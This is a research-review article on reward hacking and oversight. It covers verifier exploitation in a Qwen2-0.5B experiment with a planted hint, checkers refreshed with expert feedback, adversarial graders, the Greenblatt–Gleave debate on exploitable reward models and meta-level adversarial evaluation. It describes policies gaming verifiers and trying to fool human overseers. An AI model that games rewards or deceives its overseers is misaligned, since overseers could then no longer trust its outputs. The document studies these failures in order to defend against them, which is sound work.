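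In a neural network, answers share weights, so training on one changes the probability of others. Write $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Each is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes that group more likely fastest. The difference $u = \bar s_H-\bar s_G$ then favours accepted errors over correct answers, and $v = \bar s_G-\bar s_N$ favours correct answers over rejected ones. With $q = p_H/p$ for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, this share grows exactly when

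$$u\cdot v + q\,\|u\|^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative and is larger when errors are already common, but the first can have either sign. Suppose that correct proofs have a tidier layout than rejected ones, and that the invalid proofs the verifier accepts are even tidier. A policy that learns to be tidy then produces more correct proofs, but accepted invalid proofs increase even more, so the first term is positive. If the accepted invalid proofs were untidy, the first term could be negative, and errors might become rarer without anyone correcting them.

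The team also simulated a policy that makes a single choice in each situation. When 10% of accepted choices were wrong at the start, correctness and reward rose together for as long as the team recorded them. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### Correcting the policy with audits

An *audit* is an outside check that reveals whether one accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust each training update. They find the change to the weights that would make the audited errors less likely, remove the part that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and add the rest to the ordinary update. In their model, the verifier accepts every correct answer, so any probability the adjustment takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

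The adjustment has to be strong enough to outweigh the pressure towards errors. If it is, and if the audits cover every error the policy makes, the share of accepted answers that are wrong at time $t$ satisfies

$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the adjustment strength the overseer chooses, $\kappa$ measures how effectively the audits steer the policy, and $D$ is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. The initial errors fade, but continuing pressure can sustain some new ones. If $D$ is 0.4 and $\lambda\kappa$ is 1, up to 10% of accepted answers may still be wrong in the long run. Doubling $\lambda$ halves that maximum to 5%.

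The team then tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint that was right only in those two places, so copying it earned full reward. If the correct output was 58214, for example, the hint might be 30714.

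Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer during training raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers raised it almost as much, to 95.2%.

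This shows clearly that a modest number of true labels can reverse reward hacking, though in a setting designed to make that possible. A program could tell which answers were correct, so the audits required no human effort and were never wrong. The team had also planted a single, obvious trick for the model to exploit. On a hard-to-verify task, an audit might take an expert half an hour. R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million answers, so auditing a quarter of the accepted ones could have required as many as 1.3 million audits. A learned checker can reduce that number by applying what it learns from one label to other outputs, though it will sometimes do so wrongly.

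### Four sources of labels

An overseer can get labels from expert demonstrations, from experts who grade the policy's new outputs, from tasks with known answers, and from validators.

| Source | Cost | Where it can be used | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | One expert answer per prompt, often already written | Tasks an expert can do | Whether a particular output from the policy is good |
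| Fresh expert labels | Expert time for every output graded | Outputs an expert can judge | Faults the expert misses |
| Known answers | Very little once the problems exist | Tasks with an answer key | How to judge any other task |
| Validators | Building the test, then one run per claim | Claims a test can settle | Faults that nobody proposes for testing |

Demonstrations require little new human work because an overseer can reuse them throughout training. RARO's poetry experiment used existing poems, and the critic could compare each one with as many new attempts as the policy made. But the demonstrations don't change when the policy finds a new way to fool the critic, so they don't directly show that a new kind of bad poem is bad.

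Known answers and validators provide labels for new outputs, and RLAC's validator supplied tens of thousands of them without any expert's time. But neither is available for most of the qualities that make a story or a research plan good. To judge those qualities in the policy's latest outputs, an overseer usually has to ask an expert, so the practical question is how few expert judgments are enough.

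### Refreshing the checker with expert feedback

Ye and Benton measured this on two tasks. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the research plans and Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, to write short stories of about 1,000 words. In each task, the checker and the policy started as the same model. More capable models, Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans and Opus 4.1 for the stories, stood in for human experts. The stand-in expert wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored the output from 0 to 100.

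To find out how much improvement was possible, they first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured every other method by the fraction of that gain it achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before training}}{\text{highest achievable score}-\text{score before training}}$$

A policy trained on the uncorrected checker's scores achieved 8% of the possible gain on stories (about 3 points) and 39% on plans (about 7 points). Even these figures depended on the expert, because Ye and Benton had the expert grade the policy every 50 to 100 steps and used the last version before the expert's grades began to fall.

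Ye and Benton tried two ways of updating the checker with fresh feedback. One, which needed fewer resources, changed only the checker's instructions. The stand-in expert studied ten graded outputs and wrote a *rubric*, a list of things to look for and how much each should count. Ye and Benton generated several rubrics this way and used the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's. They trained the policy until its quality fell, then collected new grades and repeated the process.

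The other way was to fine-tune the checker to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. For stories, the largest version used 20,000 graded outputs at the start and another 10,000 after every 800 steps.

| Checker | Stories: share of possible gain | Plans: share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
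| Fine-tuned on full feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

(The comparison is with the number of samples needed to train directly on the expert's scores.)

New instructions helped with stories, but almost all of the benefit came from the first update. For plans, they did no better than the original instructions. This method used most of the expert's grades to choose between rubrics and watch for over-optimisation, so the checker learned from relatively few of them.

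Fine-tuning worked much better, but it depended on the written critiques. When Ye and Benton trained a checker to predict only the expert's scores, using as many examples as the largest version, the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. A checker trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both. A critique identifies which features lost a story marks, such as its clichés or its plot, while a checker trained only on scores has to infer them from numbers like 62.

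The timing of the labels also mattered. In one test, Ye and Benton restarted the story-writing policy and trained it against three checkers from different stages of the original run. Training against the first checker, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, didn't produce the full gain. Training against the second or third did, and both of those had also learned from a partly trained policy's stories. All three checkers agreed with the expert about equally well on the new policy's early stories, and differences appeared only after several hundred steps.

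An overseer might hope to save labels by measuring the checker's agreement with the expert once and trusting it from then on. There is a theoretical reason to expect this to work. To a first approximation, a small training step changes the expected expert score by an amount proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)\big]$$

where $R_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's score and $A_{\text{pr}}$ is the advantage calculated from the checker's scores. If the two tend to be high for the same outputs, training should improve quality. In practice, this approximation usually predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that some failures, such as incoherent or excessively long stories, cause sudden drops that a calculation based on small steps doesn't capture.

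### What a reliable stand-in expert leaves untested

The savings are large, but they might not be large enough for human experts to do the grading. Direct training took about 100,000 grades. Even a tenth of that, at half an hour per grade, would take one person two and a half years of full-time work.

A deeper limitation is that Opus 4.1, the stand-in expert, both supplied the labels and judged the results, so a good story is by definition one that it scores highly. If Opus 4.1 overrates a certain kind of ending, a checker that learns to overrate it too will seem more accurate, and the policy will get credit for writing it. The experiments therefore assume that the labels are correct and test how efficiently a checker can learn from them.

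The expert's scores seem not to have captured everything that mattered. When Ye and Benton trained a policy directly on those scores for too long, it suffered *mode collapse*, in which a model's outputs become much alike. They chose by hand when to stop. An expert that scores one story at a time can't detect that a policy keeps writing nearly the same story.

Ye and Benton also used a stand-in stronger than the policy and set aside tasks that are too difficult for any human to judge. On such tasks, fresh labels might be wrong in exactly the cases where the checker needs correcting, and a checker trained on them would learn the expert's mistakes more efficiently. (The study is also small, with two tasks and only one or two runs of each method.)

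### Training a grader where the answers are known

Stephen McAleer proposes a robust grader to avoid relying on experts for every task. The overseer trains the grader on problems with ground truth, then uses it on problems without any.

As Brown explained it, the training is a zero-sum game. A discriminator learns to tell hacked attempts from honest ones, and a generator learns to produce attempts that the discriminator misjudges. Write $h(y)$ for the true label of an attempt $y$, with 1 for a hack and 0 for honest work, and $D(y)$ for the discriminator's verdict. One simple form of the game is

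$$\max_{D}\ \min_{G}\ \Pr_{y\sim G}\big[D(y)=h(y)\big]$$

where $G$ is the generator. Suppose the generator writes a program that passes the visible tests by storing their answers. The discriminator judges it honest, but hidden tests reveal the trick. The generator scores a point, and the discriminator gets a correctly labelled example to learn from. This can continue for as long as there is computing power to pay for it, since no expert has to read anything. McAleer would then use the finished grader both to train other agents and to monitor them after training.

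But $h(y)$ is available only in the first stage, so the plan depends on the discriminator's skill transferring to tasks without ground truth. Brown pointed out that the discriminator could become very robust on tasks with ground truth and still be unreliable on the others.

Some of what a grader learns on checkable tasks would probably transfer to tasks that are hard to verify. Storing the expected answers in a program and inventing data for a report are both attempts to look successful without doing the work, and a grader that has seen thousands of varied hacks might learn to recognise what they have in common. But it could also learn to catch bad outputs in ways that don't help on other tasks. In mathematics, for example, it could reliably spot wrong answers by solving the problems itself, but that skill would be little help in judging whether a short story's ending is convincing.

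The most relevant evidence, from the experiments on unfamiliar exploits, is discouraging. Auditors trained on sycophancy were barely better than chance at recognising gamed code tests, and text scorers gained little protection against a kind of edit they hadn't trained on. Those results concern transfer between kinds of exploit, and transfer to tasks without known answers could be harder because what counts as good work changes along with the exploits.

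An overseer could estimate the transfer by holding back a whole field that has known answers. For example, it could train the grader on mathematics and programming, then measure how well the grader detects bad answers to medical questions that doctors have settled. A poor result would be a strong warning, but a good one would be less conclusive because hacks may be easier to spot on settled questions than on open ones.

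### Whether exploitation only costs more labels

If experts can keep supplying correct labels, the only problem with an exploitable checker may be the expense. AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Adam Gleave discussed this possibility in a 2023 exchange.

It began with *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from the organisation FAR AI. The agenda's argument is that most plans for aligning a powerful system depend on helper models to train or check it, and that such plans will fail if the main system exploits the helpers. It rates this risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward and low to medium for plain imitation, where the model only has to match a set of demonstrations. (An adversarial discriminator of expert answers falls between the two. Its goal is imitation, but the policy pursues that goal through a learned score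 that it can exploit.)

The organisation's evidence came from the board game Go. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The adversary won 94 games out of 100 after training with 8% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of its two strategies, simple enough for a human amateur to learn, was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. Both the team and KataGo's lead developer tried to remove the weakness, but neither had succeeded at the time. The rules of Go give every game a correct label for who won, but those labels were not enough to make KataGo robust.

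Greenblatt doubted that this matters much for training with human feedback. When the policy finds a weakness in the reward model, people rate the resulting outputs badly, and retraining fixes that weakness. The reward model only has to be good enough on what the current policy produces until the next batch of labels arrives. On this view, poor robustness means that training needs more human labels, and developers already have a commercial reason to reduce that number. He also thought that occasionally rewarding the policy for exploiting the checker would have mostly harmless effects on what it learns in general.

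Replying in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave largely accepted this for the ordinary case, in which people rate the policy's recent outputs and the reward model learns from their ratings. At worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next without ever becoming useful, which would probably not be very dangerous.

But he thought the number of labels could be a serious problem in itself, because it might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. Suppose a policy can combine any of twenty stylistic tricks. A checker that learns to discount each trick from one example needs only twenty labels, but one that has to be trained on every combination needs about a million. Gleave added that the number of labels needed may vary greatly between tasks, and that developers under commercial pressure may use less reliable substitutes when good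 labels are too expensive.

Ye and Benton's results support Greenblatt's view for work that an expert can judge. Their policies did exploit the checker, but fresh feedback corrected this with much less expert labelling than grading every output would have taken. The number of labels needed didn't grow out of control, at least on two tasks over fairly short runs. The results also agree with Greenblatt's point that a checker needs to be accurate only on outputs like the current policy's, since the improvement came from labels on the policy's recent outputs.

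Gleave's other objection is harder to answer. If an output is too complex for a person to judge, the person cannot provide the correction the process depends on, and collecting more labels doesn't help. Greenblatt thought his argument also covered methods in which AI models help people judge such outputs. Gleave disagreed, but offered what he considered the best case for Greenblatt's view. These methods already have to deal with people who answer "I don't know". A checker could learn to give the same answer when an output looks suspicious, and the overseer could then examine that output more closely with AI help. The checker would only have to recognise that the output is unusual, which is probably easier than judging it correctly, although Gleave considered even this far from solved.

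The two positions are closer than they appear. Greenblatt agreed that the policy must not be able to fool the human judges, but he considered this separate from the problem of weaknesses in the reward model. If people's labels are right, a fooled checker wastes time and money. If the policy can fool the people too, retraining teaches the checker their mistakes. The FAR AI agenda includes both this danger and the possibility that the policy exploits the checker faster than people can correct it, which *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns about.

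### Trying to defeat the oversight on purpose

Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, have proposed *meta-level adversarial evaluation*, a way to find out whether a policy could fool the whole oversight process, including the people in it. A separate team tries to train a model to produce work that the overseer rates highly but the team knows is bad. Ordinary adversarial testing instead looks for inputs that make a model fail.

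The team needs its own source of ground truth. It can check outputs more thoroughly than is practical during training, or use information that it withholds from the overseer. For example, if an overseer wants to train a model to forecast political events, the team could use events from several years ago and show the overseer only what people knew at the time. The overseer would find these forecasts as hard to judge as new ones, but the team would know what happened.

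If the team can train such a model, the overseer can use the examples of its own failures to improve the process before relying on it. If a capable team tries hard and fails, the overseer has some reason to trust its labels for that model and that kind of task. Greenblatt and Shlegeris intend the test to be repeated for each model and each use, so that nobody has to assume that oversight that worked for a weaker model will work for a stronger one.

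This could also check McAleer's grader, since the team could make a task hard for the grader to verify while keeping the answer to itself. The check's value depends on the substitute task being about as hard to judge as the real one. Old forecasts may be easier to judge if the grader's training data includes the outcome, and some tasks, such as judging a new idea in philosophy, may have no close substitute with a known answer. The proposal also works better for serious misconduct than for mediocre work. A team can usually stage a clear case of sabotage and see whether the overseer notices, but would find it much harder to show that a policy could have written a better research plan than the one it submitted.
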